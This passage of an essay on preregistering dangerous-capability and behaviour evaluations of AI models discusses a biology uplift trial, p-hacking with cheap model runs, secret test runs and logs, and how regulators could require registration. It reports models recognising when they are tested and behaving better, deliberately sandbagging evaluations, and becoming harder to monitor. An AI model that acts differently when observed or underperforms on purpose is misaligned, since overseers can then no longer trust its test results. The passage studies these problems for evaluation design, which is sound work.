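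Under the invented record, the developer would publish both figures, act on the original one and ask the custodian for ten new tasks for a newly registered test. This would frustrate an honest developer that had found a flaw in its test. But if late exclusions could clear a model, every developer just above the cutoff would have a reason to search its model's successes for memorized answers, and no reason to search the failures for broken tasks.

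## AI studies that were preregistered and what they found

The closest AI counterpart to a registered drug trial is an uplift study from the summer of 2025. Active Site, a nonprofit that measures what AI can do in biology, tested whether AI models help people with almost no laboratory experience do the kind of work needed to build a virus. Models were already outscoring experts on written biology tests, but that might not help a beginner do hands-on laboratory work.

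### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomized trial with 153 participants, mostly undergraduates. An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. Over eight weeks, both groups could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts.

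Participants worked alone on five tasks. The organizers told them what to achieve but not how, and had them pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Three core tasks stood in for building a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning) and producing a harmless virus. The other two were measuring out tiny volumes of liquid with a micropipette and measuring a quantity of RNA. The primary outcome was the share of participants who completed all three core tasks.

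Participants knew whether they had an AI model, but the investigators, assessors and statisticians did not know who was in which group. Two coordinators who took no part in the assessment collected the samples, and the assessors received them in mixed batches.

Four people in the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with five in the internet group. The table also gives the success rates the organizers had assumed when deciding how many people to recruit. The P values are one-sided, so they test only whether AI helped.

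| Task | Assumed (internet, AI) | Observed (internet, AI) | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks (primary outcome) | 18.8%, 40.4% | 6.6%, 5.2% | 0.759 |
| Cell culture | 53%, 58% | 55%, 69% | 0.059 |
| Molecular cloning | 58.5%, 85.5% | 18%, 16% | 0.752 |
| Virus production | 42%, 63% | 12%, 18% | 0.192 |
| RNA measurement | Not given | 7%, 10% | 0.290 |
| Micropipetting | Not given | 78%, 82% | 0.329 |

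The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was significant. It also finished cell culture about six days sooner on average. Hong and colleagues then divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group completed the step.

After seeing these results, the researchers fitted a Bayesian model that pooled all five tasks. It estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. For the core sequence, the model's estimate was 1.32, even though the AI group had completed the sequence slightly less often (a ratio of 0.79). The two figures differ because the sequence had only nine successes, which provide very little information, so the model relies heavily on results from the other tasks. The positive estimate therefore depends on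 AI helping to a similar degree with different tasks, which is doubtful because it seemed to help with cell culture but not with cloning.

### The registered plan and the published paper

The organizers registered the trial twice on AsPredicted, a website that time-stamps research plans. The first registration, made before participants started, specified the primary outcome, a one-sided test, and the times at which a public random-number service would supply the numbers for assigning people to groups. The organizers filed the second registration, which contained the full analysis plan, after the trial had started but before the analysts learned who was in which group.

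Only the first was strictly a preregistration, because some of the data existed before the second. Drug trials allow a similar delay for the full analysis plan. The paper discloses several changes made during the study.

| Item | Original version | Version used | When it changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting error allowed before moving on | 5% | 10% | Day 2 |
| DNA required in the cloning task | 5 micrograms | 1 microgram | Before anyone submitted a sample |
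| Virus required, in genome copies per milliliter | 100 billion | 20 billion | After the trial, before unblinding |
| Test for the primary outcome | Two-proportion z-test | Fisher's exact test | In the second registration, before unblinding |
| Pooled estimate across tasks | None | Bayesian model | After the results |

The virus threshold matters most, because virus production is part of the primary outcome and the organizers made the threshold five times easier to meet after the last session. They say they had given participants too little DNA to reach the original figure. They didn't know who was in which group, so they could hardly have steered the result toward either one. But the main results use only the new threshold, so readers can't tell how many of the nine successful participants would have met the old one. The change also meant that more people in the AI group succeeded at virus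 production (14) than reached its "milestone" (ten), which was supposed to mark an intermediate stage.

Before unblinding, Active Site's team replaced the z-test with Fisher's exact test because the z-test is unreliable when successes are rare. On the primary outcome, the z-test would have given a P value of about 0.64, which leads to the same conclusion. On cell culture, however, the simplest version of the z-test gives 0.042, just under the 5% threshold, while Fisher's exact test gives 0.059, so the change happened to weaken the case that AI helps. (A common correction to the z-test also gives 0.059.) A team that picked its test after unblinding could have chosen whether the cell culture result was significant.

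These are only the disclosed deviations. Hong and colleagues also link to their plans and code, so a team like Goldacre's could look for undisclosed ones.

### Headlines that the data would have allowed

Without registration, the organizers or a developer could have used accurate numbers from this study to support opposite conclusions. Organizers who wanted to show that AI is dangerous could have led with cell culture and counted only the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions. Among those, 80% succeeded with AI and 63% without it (P = 0.025). Some drug trials have made the same switch from an intention-to-treat to a per-protocol analysis. A developer that wanted to show its models were safe could have led with molecular cloning, where the AI group did slightly worse.

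The study calculated P values for six outcomes, once for everyone and once for regular attenders. Because the plan named one primary outcome, readers can see that 0.025 was the lowest of these 12 values. That value is also one-sided, and the two-sided test that most drug trials use would give about 0.05.

Hong and colleagues put the nonsignificant primary outcome first in their abstract and label the Bayesian estimate as post hoc. Active Site's summary for general readers, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, also gives the primary outcome first, but it puts the likely effect on the average novice between 0.69 and 2.4 times without mentioning that this range comes from the post hoc Bayesian model. The registered analysis gives a much wider range, from 0.24 to 2.62.

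The finding about the 22 steps also depends on a choice that the organizers had not registered. One step in virus production was to get a fluorescent protein into more than 5% of the cells. The preregistered milestone was 25%, and ten people in each group reached it. Registration allowed readers to find this milestone even though Active Site emphasized the more favorable measure.

### What forecasters had expected

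Active Site also arranged for outsiders to predict the primary outcome before anyone knew it. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes how the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people for predictions. The 77 included 30 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions on many subjects.

| Median forecast | Internet only | Internet plus AI |
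|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The median forecasts of the 30 biosecurity experts fell between those of the other two groups. The virologists, who knew the most about the work, made the least accurate forecasts, but there were only 17 of them, so the difference could be due to chance.

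These forecasts are useful because people who hear a surprising result often decide they had expected it all along. These show that most experts had expected AI to make a big difference, so the result should have changed some minds, and it had a small effect. The institute also asked for the probability of a human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion in damage. After learning the trial's result, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

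Forecasters also recorded how the results of a repeat trial in 2026 would change their estimates of the outbreak risk. If 25% of the AI group and 5% of the internet group completed the core tasks, their median estimate would rise to 0.7%. This resembles a decision rule written before the result, although the forecasters committed only to a new estimate, not to any action. An AI developer could similarly register which result would make it add safeguards.

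### Why a null result is only partly reassuring

The most obvious criticism is that so few people succeeded. The organizers had planned for a 90% chance of detecting the effect they assumed. They calculate that they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, given the success rate they observed in the internet group. To have a 90% chance of detecting an increase from 6.6% to 13.2%, they would have needed about 350 people per group, more than four times as many as they had.

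Active Site replies that the result still gives some confidence that there was no large effect. That depends on what "large" means. The organizers designed the trial to detect an increase from 18.8% to 40.4%, which is 21.6 percentage points, or a little more than double. The registered analysis excludes a gain of 21.6 points, since the upper end of its interval is 6.9, but it doesn't exclude a doubling, because the interval for the ratio extends to 2.62. The ratio is probably more important for biological weapons, since doubling the number of capable people would double the number of potential attackers, even if that number is small. If the threshold were a doubling, a developer could not have used this trial to clear a model under a rule like the one in the invented cyberattack record, which requires the developer to rule out the danger.

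Another objection is that novices are the wrong people to study. Someone with a biology degree who is stuck on one step knows what to ask and can recognize a bad answer, so AI may make experts dangerous long before it does the same for beginners. But there are far more beginners, so even a small improvement among them might matter. METR, which helped run the trial, agrees that someone should study experts too, but warns that such trials will be harder. Teams of experts are difficult to recruit, and success is harder to define when the task is to design something new.

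Even as a test of novices, the trial may underestimate what AI can do. Everyone received four hours of training in using AI models, yet 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture, an easy way to ask whether their cells looked healthy. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Skilled elicitation might have produced better results, though participants who used the models more did not do significantly better at cell culture. The trial measured what ordinary beginners get out of a model, so its results aren't an upper limit on the danger.

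The models were also out of date. OpenAI released GPT-5 during the trial, and by the time the paper came out in February 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both released newer models. Hong and colleagues noticed that the models often gave participants wrong DNA sequences and materials in the cloning task. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a later analysis of the participants' transcripts by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, also found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, and that models from 2026 were more accurate. Lack of manual skill was therefore not the only thing holding participants back. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, by Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, goes further and argues that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience offers little protection.

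But better advice on paper doesn't prove that more beginners would succeed. The only way to find out is to repeat the trial. A registered plan also helps here because a second team can use the same tasks and thresholds, so any change in the success rate is more likely to come from better models or more skillful users than from a new definition of success. Forecasters who had seen the 2025 result expected only a modest change. Their median prediction was that 7% of the AI group would succeed in 2026 and 11% in 2030.

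### Uplift studies without a registered plan

Two other recent uplift studies in biology mention no preregistration. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes one of them, a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce proinsulin, a precursor of insulin. Five could use OpenAI's o1 and the internet, and five could use only the internet. The size of the difference between the two groups depends on what counts as success.

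| Measure of success | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Finished all three days on the first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Laboratory test confirmed proinsulin | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

The AI group's success rate was three times the comparison group's by the first measure but only a third higher by the second. If AI had no effect, chance alone would favor the AI group at least as strongly as the first result did about a quarter of the time. Romero-Severson and colleagues report all three measures and don't claim to have proved anything.

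They also object to any formal hypothesis testing in uplift studies. They argue that people differ too much in aptitude and motivation, and that researchers learn more by watching how participants use the AI. In early sessions with a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak, volunteers kept getting instructions to press a red button that their equipment didn't have. No one would have thought to register that as an outcome. This is a good argument for exploratory studies, though preregistration doesn't prevent researchers from reporting surprises. It is less persuasive for a study used to decide whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. Romero-Severson and colleagues say that nobody currently needs a single yes-or-no answer from uplift studies, but a developer with an if-then commitment does need one.

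The other study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), took place entirely on computers and gave 57 novices questions and programming tasks from eight biology tests. It reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than those without it, but that figure is an odds ratio, which exaggerates the difference if read as a ratio of scores. Accuracy was about 5% without AI and just over 17% with it, or roughly 3.4 times as high. This is still a large effect, and the interval for the odds ratio (2.63 to 6.87) is well above 1, which would mean no effect.

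The design was looser than Active Site's. Ten participants, who answered most of the question-based tests, alternated between working with and without AI instead of being randomly assigned. The researchers stopped collecting data early on one test after some participants found its questions online. On another, they accidentally left out part of the instructions in the version they gave to people. That was the only test on which AI didn't help, and Zhang and colleagues suggest this was because participants had received the key scientific paper in advance. The explanation is plausible, but they offer it after seeing the result. One safeguard was that the researchers who ran the sessions didn't see the results until data collection had ended. But without a registered plan, readers can't tell whether the researchers had always intended to combine the tests in this way.

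Models are much better at answering questions at a computer than at keeping cells alive, so this comparison can't show that AI looks helpful only in unregistered studies.

### Too slow for a product launch

A trial like Active Site's takes far longer than developers usually allow for testing, which is typically the few days or weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. METR reports that four people worked on the trial full-time for more than a year. They had to design and pilot the tasks, get ethical approval and recruit participants before the eight weeks of sessions began. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running, and the paper was published six months after the last session.

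Money was less of an obstacle. The trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. METR estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test cost $0.4 million and that LAB-Bench, another biology benchmark, cost $2.9 million. A benchmark can be reused on every new model, which would make it much cheaper in the long run, but METR points out that benchmarks often become too easy for new models within months. Most of a trial's costs are fixed, so having the same participants use another model adds little to the total. METR thinks the main shortage is of people who can organize such a trial.

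METR therefore doesn't expect developers to run a trial for every release. It proposes separate trials about twice a year, each covering several models, to check whether the quicker benchmarks are measuring the right thing. Romero-Severson and colleagues similarly suggest running a few large studies to find out exactly where AI helps people, then turning those points into tests that developers can quickly repeat on new models.

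Under METR's proposal, a developer could release a model up to six months before a trial measured its effect on novices. METR accepts this only if the developer can still tighten the safeguards afterward and the risk in the meantime is tolerable. The first condition rules out open-weight models, because a developer can't take back weights it has published. METR also advises developers to build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, since filters for biological and chemical weapons probably took months to develop.

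## Unrecorded trial runs, weak tests and models that recognize a test

Active Site could hardly have run its trial in secret and registered it afterward, because recruiting participants and getting ethical approval involved too many people. Drug companies face the same obstacle, so a registry entry dated before the first patient enrolls is good evidence that the sponsor had no results when it chose the primary outcome. But an AI developer can run many tests in minutes, look at the scores and register a plan the same afternoon. Even a genuine time stamp would therefore be very weak evidence that the developer chose its plan before seeing results.

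### When an experiment costs a dollar

In *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, Horton (2023) doubts that preregistration can work when experiments are quick and inexpensive to repeat. Horton, an economist, used language models as stand-ins for people in economics experiments, at a total cost of about $50. Horton thinks registries work because an ordinary experiment has a large fixed cost, so researchers can't afford to run it repeatedly before committing to a plan. When an experiment costs $1 and takes 30 seconds, Horton writes, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be". Horton would prefer researchers to publish code that lets anyone rerun the experiment at the push of a button.

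A later version of *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, written with Filippas and Manning, concedes that researchers can easily "prompt hack" by trying prompts until one gives the answer they want. It again recommends making code public, and also recommends repeating each experiment with many variations of the prompt, for example by translating it into another language and back.

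Vaccaro concludes instead that if low costs let researchers try many versions, something else has to limit how many they try. Reviews of published medical studies have the same problem, because anyone can cheaply reanalyze the existing data. Researchers register these reviews in a database called PROSPERO because they have so much freedom over which studies to include. Vaccaro also points out that public code lets readers repeat the version that worked but doesn't show the versions that failed, which busy reviewers are unlikely to look for.

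Horton is right that a time stamp is weaker evidence when tests are easy to run. But rerunning a test to check its result works least well for dangerous-capability evaluations, which outsiders can seldom repeat. Because developers often can't publish everything for readers to check, as an economist can, the case for registration is stronger for them.

Vaccaro's safeguards, such as the account of pilot tests and a declaration that data collection hasn't begun, depend on honesty, and Vaccaro accepts that some researchers could lie. Lying is probably riskier for a company than for a lone researcher, because many employees work on its tests and the tests leave records. OpenAI reports that its security measures for developing GPT-6 Astra include monitoring full records of the model's actions and reasoning. Such records could expose a false declaration, as company documents exposed the outcome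 switching in Study 329, but only if someone outside the company saw them.

Secret runs also help a dishonest developer less if it has to run the test again after registering it. In the earlier biology example, 11% of single runs fell below the threshold by luck. Suppose the developer repeats the test privately until it gets such a score, then registers the plan and runs the test once more. If the runs are independent, the official score still has an 11% chance of falling below the threshold. If the runs have a correlation of 0.5 because they use the same questions, the chance is about 33%.

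The developer gains much more if it finds a poor prompt during its private runs. With the poor prompt from the biology example, the official score would fall below the threshold 69% of the time. A plan registered after secret runs can therefore still remove much of the effect of luck, but it doesn't correct a weak setup.

### Registering a test for a model nobody has released

In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) propose a way for researchers to rule out secret runs. Researchers finalize their procedure using current models and register it, along with rules for which future models are eligible. They then run the test on the first eligible model released afterward. They can't have tuned the procedure to that model, because they had no access to it when they registered.

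Thomas and colleagues tested whether this would stop a dishonest researcher, using two tasks with known answers. In one, models judged whether a human or an AI had written each of 100 reviews of scientific papers. The reviews dated from 2020, before chatbots were widely available, so AI had presumably written none of them. In the other, models read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. No treatment was given between the two days, and the second day was lower in about half the pairs, but a dishonest researcher might want to show that a treatment had reduced eating.

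The team tried 11 configurations on 20 models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Some configurations nudged the model toward the desired answer, for instance by describing polished wording as a possible sign of AI. Others changed how random the answers were or presented ten items at once. Whenever a configuration produced a false finding on one model, the team checked whether it did the same on the next model released.

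| | Peer reviews | Food diaries |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 0% written by AI | Second day lower in 50% of pairs |
| Counted as a false finding | 3% or more | 53% or more |
| False findings among all usable results | 23 of 197 (12%) | 44 of 184 (24%) |
| False findings that recurred on the next model | 6 of 23 (26%) | 12 of 44 (27%) |

The manipulation thus failed to carry over in 73.9% of cases for the reviews and 72.7% for the diaries. Most of these comparisons used models that were already available, but Thomas and colleagues also followed their own advice and registered their procedure on March 25, 2026. The next eligible model, xAI's Grok 4.20, was released six days later. Of the seven configurations that had produced a false finding on the previous model, six failed to do so on Grok 4.20.

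A researcher could try to manipulate the result by registering the configuration that had worked best on the latest model, or the one that had worked most often so far, but this failed at least 60% of the time. The method didn't seem to hide real effects. When the team resampled the diaries so that the second day really was lower more often, a test on the next model detected the difference about as reliably as a repeat test on the same model. The median wait for a new model was only ten days.

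Waiting for a new model without registering a plan would not have been enough to rule out false findings. Four of the six models released after March 25 still gave a false finding under at least one configuration, so a researcher free to search across configurations could have found it. Thomas and colleagues also doubt that varying the prompt solves the problem, because researchers can choose which variations to report.

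The diary result is less impressive than it looks, because most of the false findings were probably luck. A configuration that had produced one on one model was barely more likely than any other to produce one on the next (27% compared with 24%). A model guessing at random would reach 53% on 100 pairs about 31% of the time, and only two of the 184 results reached 59%, the threshold for statistical significance with 100 pairs. Thomas and colleagues chose the 53% bar deliberately, to make small shifts visible. The experiment is therefore good evidence that lucky results seldom recur on a new model, but weaker evidence about deliberate manipulation. In the peer review task, false findings recurred more than twice as often as they would by chance, so some of those configurations probably did have a lasting effect.

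### Why a developer's own next model is different

A developer has its next model long before anyone else does, so it can privately test checkpoints before registering a plan for a model that is new to the public. It also chooses which version to release and when, and it could train the model to do well or badly on the registered test. Thomas and colleagues designed their method for researchers who use other companies' models and can't do any of these things.

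The next model in the experiment also usually came from a different company, and models from the same company may share weaknesses. When the team presented ten peer reviews at once, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 gave a false finding in eight of nine combinations of model and configuration. The effect disappeared in Opus 4.7. Among Anthropic's models, four of eight false findings in the peer review task recurred on the company's next model. Thomas and colleagues report that the manipulation failed at least half the time for every company, but warn that these figures come from very few cases.

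A developer that wants a low score would also use a different kind of manipulation, since it might try to hide a real ability, whereas the 11 configurations were attempts to create an effect that didn't exist. Cutting a model's computing budget or removing its tools would probably lower most models' scores, so this method should also work quite well on the next model. And a developer that kept to a configuration chosen on an older model would give up the adaptive elicitation that a dangerous-capability evaluation needs.

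Outsiders could use the method almost unchanged. A university or government institute could register a test today for a particular company's next model, which it could not have tested beforehand. A low cost would also let a small team repeat the test for every release.

### Making secret runs harder

A developer could register its plan before it starts the final stage of training. It then couldn't base the plan on the finished model's scores, although earlier models and checkpoints would give it a good idea of what to expect. Reuel and colleagues go further and ask for a public, time-stamped design before anyone builds the evaluation, which also makes it harder to pick tasks based on how a model does on them.

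A developer that registers a test early can still train the model a little more and test it again if it dislikes the result. In the invented cyberattack test, a model at the 50% threshold had about a 3% chance of wrongly passing. If the developer tried ten slightly different checkpoints, each with new tasks, the chance that at least one would pass would be 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26%. A small project on AI-written content, *Aegix Pulse* (2026), dealt with this by limiting how often the team could modify its system, keeping all failed attempts and never reusing the final test data as fresh evidence once the team had seen them. A frontier developer could adopt the last two rules fairly easily, but limiting modifications would be harder because frontier developers change their models constantly.

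Having an outside body hold the test questions, as in the invented cyberattack test, gives better protection. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) recommends that independent bodies control access to the questions. The developer could still rehearse on similar tasks. It would also see the questions once the model answered them on the developer's computers, so the outside body would need new ones for the next test.

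*Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a technical solution to this second problem. The test runs inside a sealed area of a computer chip that keeps the model secret from the evaluators and the questions secret from the developer. The hardware then signs a statement of which test ran on which model. A prototype worked, but it cost 21.7 times as much as running the same test on GPUs, the chips that normally run large models. The signed statement also can't rule out that the developer ran other tests elsewhere.

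Outsiders would need a record of every run to find those other tests. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), a paper on using AI to assess grant applications, describes a suitable kind of log. The software gives each entry a cryptographic fingerprint, then combines the fingerprints in pairs until one represents the whole log. If the developer regularly gives that final fingerprint to an outsider, the developer can still add entries but can't delete or alter old ones without detection.

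The log is useful only if every run goes into it. A developer could set up its computers to block any evaluation that has no log entry, but its own engineers would control those computers. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes that researchers register plans for high-risk work with an authority, so that bypassing registration would itself be a flagrant violation. Applying the same legal rule to evaluations might help, because an investigator who found an unlogged run wouldn't have to prove that the developer meant to hide a bad result.

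Outsiders can also rerun tests after a model's release, as Horton recommends, but they may not be testing what the developer tested. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes evaluators' attempts to do this with one of Anthropic's models. When the model's safeguards flagged a question in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, an older model answered instead, and evaluators had to search separate logs to learn which model had given each answer. Evaluators who used the model through the API got a refusal, and could either count it as a failure or send the question to the older model. They couldn't independently test Claude Mythos 5 because Anthropic hadn't released it publicly.

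Evaluators with special access can provide a stronger check than a public rerun, though they depend on the developer's cooperation. Anthropic reports, for example, that METR's tests of Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 agreed with part of its own assessment. Questions held by outsiders seem the most useful of all these measures because, unlike a log that the developer can bypass, they work even if the developer wants to cheat.

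### Weak tests that follow the plan

A developer can also register a bad test and run it as planned, much as some drug companies did with unfair comparators. A dangerous-capability evaluation might be so hard that even a dangerous model would fail it, and a behavioral test might be so small or mild that even a badly behaved model would pass.

Suppose human experts who could break into a typical company network take the invented cyberattack test and solve only 40% of the tasks. A model with the same ability would have an 83% chance of scoring low enough for the developer to rule out the danger. Readers of the registered plan could not tell that the test was too hard unless the developer had also tested the experts. Requiring an expert score alongside the threshold would be an inexpensive way to catch this problem.

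Published thresholds often leave the developer room to choose such a test. One of the two conditions for OpenAI's "Critical" threshold in cybersecurity is that a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. A developer registering a test for this condition would decide how many systems count as "many" and how well defended they should be. It would also know how its previous model had done, so it could often predict which versions of the test its next model would fail.

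The main weakness of behavior tests may be their size. A model that misbehaves in one of every 1,000 conversations has about a 90% chance of passing a test of 100 conversations without a failure. The developer would need about 3,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* therefore proposes that developers register the failure rate a test should be able to detect, as well as the rule for interpreting the result. Readers could then see before the test whether it is too small for a clean result to mean much.

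A test may also be weak because the developer doesn't know how to draw out the model's full abilities. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, cite a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a common type of software flaw. With better tools, the same model exploited 71% in one attempt and 100% in several. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations can show what a model can do but can't establish an upper limit on its abilities. They make a partial exception for misuse by people, since evaluators need only be better than the attackers at drawing out those abilities.

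Some developers have adopted rules against weak settings. For an August 2026 update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI measured capabilities at maximum reasoning effort, which it described as a way to get an upper bound. Fixing this rule in advance is sensible, but a test that follows it can still understate a model's capabilities. GPT-6 Astra's ARC scores, for example, depended heavily on the test setup even at maximum effort.

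Once a weak test is registered, critics can object to it, as they can to an unfair drug trial, but someone must have the power to require changes. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* suggests that independent evaluators should judge whether a test is large and broad enough to support the developer's claim. That role is closer to a drug regulator's than a registry's.

### Models that know they are being tested

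A migraine pill works the same way whether or not the patient is in a trial, but a language model can often recognize a test from the wording of the task, an ability known as evaluation awareness. If it then behaves better than it would in ordinary use, the developer can follow an excellent plan exactly and still get a misleading result. The model might also deliberately do badly on a dangerous-capability evaluation, which researchers call sandbagging.

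GPT-6 Astra is the clearest recent example of a model that recognizes tests. Transformer, a publication that covers AI, reports that Astra mentioned being tested in its written reasoning much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator that tested Astra early, found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of samples at high reasoning effort, according to the trade news site Forkast. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehavior "do not provide substantial evidence" either way about its alignment, meaning whether it pursues the aims its developers intended. OpenAI acknowledges in its system card that evaluation awareness limits what its alignment tests can show.

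Anthropic has found the same tendency. Its report on Claude Sonnet 5 says the model mentions being tested significantly more often than Anthropic's earlier models did. Anthropic also found significant rates of evaluation awareness in Claude Mythos 5, which the model did not always put into words. Counting how often a model mentions a test will therefore miss some of the times it recognizes one.

Recognizing a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Sheshadri and colleagues in which only five of 25 models had a compliance gap above 1%. The gap is the difference in how readily a model follows requests when it seems to be observed and when it doesn't. The paper also cites a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues, which found that voiced awareness had a limited effect on behavior. These results are reassuring about many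 models, but the first study predates the models with the high rates of awareness described above. A developer would need to measure the effect separately for each new model.

A registered plan could at least state how the developer will measure a model's awareness of being tested, and that a reassuring result will count as inconclusive if awareness exceeds a set level. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) measures both how well a model recognizes tests and how recognizable each benchmark is, so it could help an evaluator measure awareness and choose less obvious tests. The cutoff for awareness would be somewhat arbitrary, but a developer that had registered it couldn't decide after a good result that 41% was acceptable.

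Publishing the plan could make the test easier for later models to recognize if a detailed description ends up in their training data. A sealed registration would reduce this risk until the custodian releases the plan. The developer could then retire the test.

Developers can also watch what their models do in ordinary use. OpenAI monitors Astra for misaligned behavior whenever customers use it with tools, although the system card that announced this reports that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Useful evidence can also come from tests designed to measure something else. In 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the catastrophic risk posed by misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing a series of disclosed incidents involving models' behavior during cybersecurity evaluations.

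## Who could require registration of AI evaluations

An ethics committee can stop a drug trial from starting, a journal can refuse to publish it, and a regulator can keep the drug off the market. Each can therefore insist that researchers register the trial first. AI developers rarely need ethics approval to test a model, and they publish their own model reports, so nobody has the power that medical editors used in 2005 to require registration. The closest match is a government's power over a model's release. Several laws and proposals give governments some of that power, but they mostly require a report after testing rather than a plan before it.

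### The European code

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess systemic risks, such as large-scale cyberattacks or humans losing control of a model. Providers can comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice. According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, regulators presume that signatories are complying with the Act, which reduces the signatories' paperwork. *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Hill, 2025) reports that the Commission's AI Office can enforce the rules from August 2026 for new models and August 2027 for existing ones. Fines can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

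Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the code, developers write two documents. The first is a framework that sets measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do and describes the safeguards for each tier. The developer must finalize it at least two weeks before putting a model on the market. The second is a model report, which normally goes to the AI Office by the day of release. It covers the results, scoring and elicitation, and includes at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

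The framework resembles a registry entry, since it commits the developer to thresholds before release. But it describes methods only in general terms, and the developer may finalize it after testing has begun. The chapter considers 20 business days long enough for most evaluations. An evaluation of that length that ends on launch day starts ten business days before the two-week deadline. (The framework is also due within four weeks of the developer notifying the Commission about a model, which may come earlier.)

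A developer can also update its framework, as long as it records what it changed, why and when, and sends the new version to the AI Office within five business days. It could raise a threshold after seeing a high score and explain the decision in the changelog. The AI Office would have both versions and could ask for the test records, which developers must keep for ten years. The public might see none of these documents, because developers have to publish only summaries, and only where these are necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

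This would become registration if the developer also had to send the AI Office its plan for each full evaluation before starting it. The experts who chaired the drafting suggested reviewing the chapter about every two years, so mid-2027 would be a natural time for the change. They also wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people. Without enough staff, the office could leave many plans unread.

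### American laws and bills

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework explaining how they set and assess capability thresholds. They must follow the framework and publish summaries of their risk assessments by the time they release a new model. If they make a material change to the framework, they have 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. A developer that promised in its framework to register its tests would break the law by failing to register them, but developers don't have to make that promise.

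New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and, after amendments, closely follows California's law. But it gives developers 72 hours instead of 15 days to report a serious safety incident, and it creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. Like California's law, it relies on a published framework and later reports, and doesn't require a plan for each test.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals in Congress. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use or release. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards and,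 like MONITOR, would rely on independent organizations to check models. *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026) describes the FRONTIER Act's original July version, which called for model cards, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that depended on the developer's size.

None of the three, as Hashim and colleagues describe them, would make developers register plans before testing. Any of them could support such a rule, because the regulator could refuse to consider a result that had no registered plan. The SAFE AI Act may need such a rule, because it would let the government require companies to set and obey limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. A company that could choose its test afterward could probably find one on which growth had been slow.

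### Voluntary standards and testing agreements

NIST, the US standards agency, has drafted NIST AI 800-2, guidance on benchmark tests. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on the draft until March 31, 2026 and describes it as voluntary guidance, so it could recommend a plan but not require one. NIST's AITE program is closer to registration. NIST specifies each task, provides the data, then scores and posts the submissions, so developers can't choose a metric that favors their systems. However, the first tasks concern quantum dots, genomics and video, which are very different from dangerous-capability evaluations.

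The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, the group of government institutes that endorsed preregistration, wrote its guidance for third-party evaluators. UK AISI expects the guidance to make evaluations easier to compare, but the guidance doesn't bind developers.

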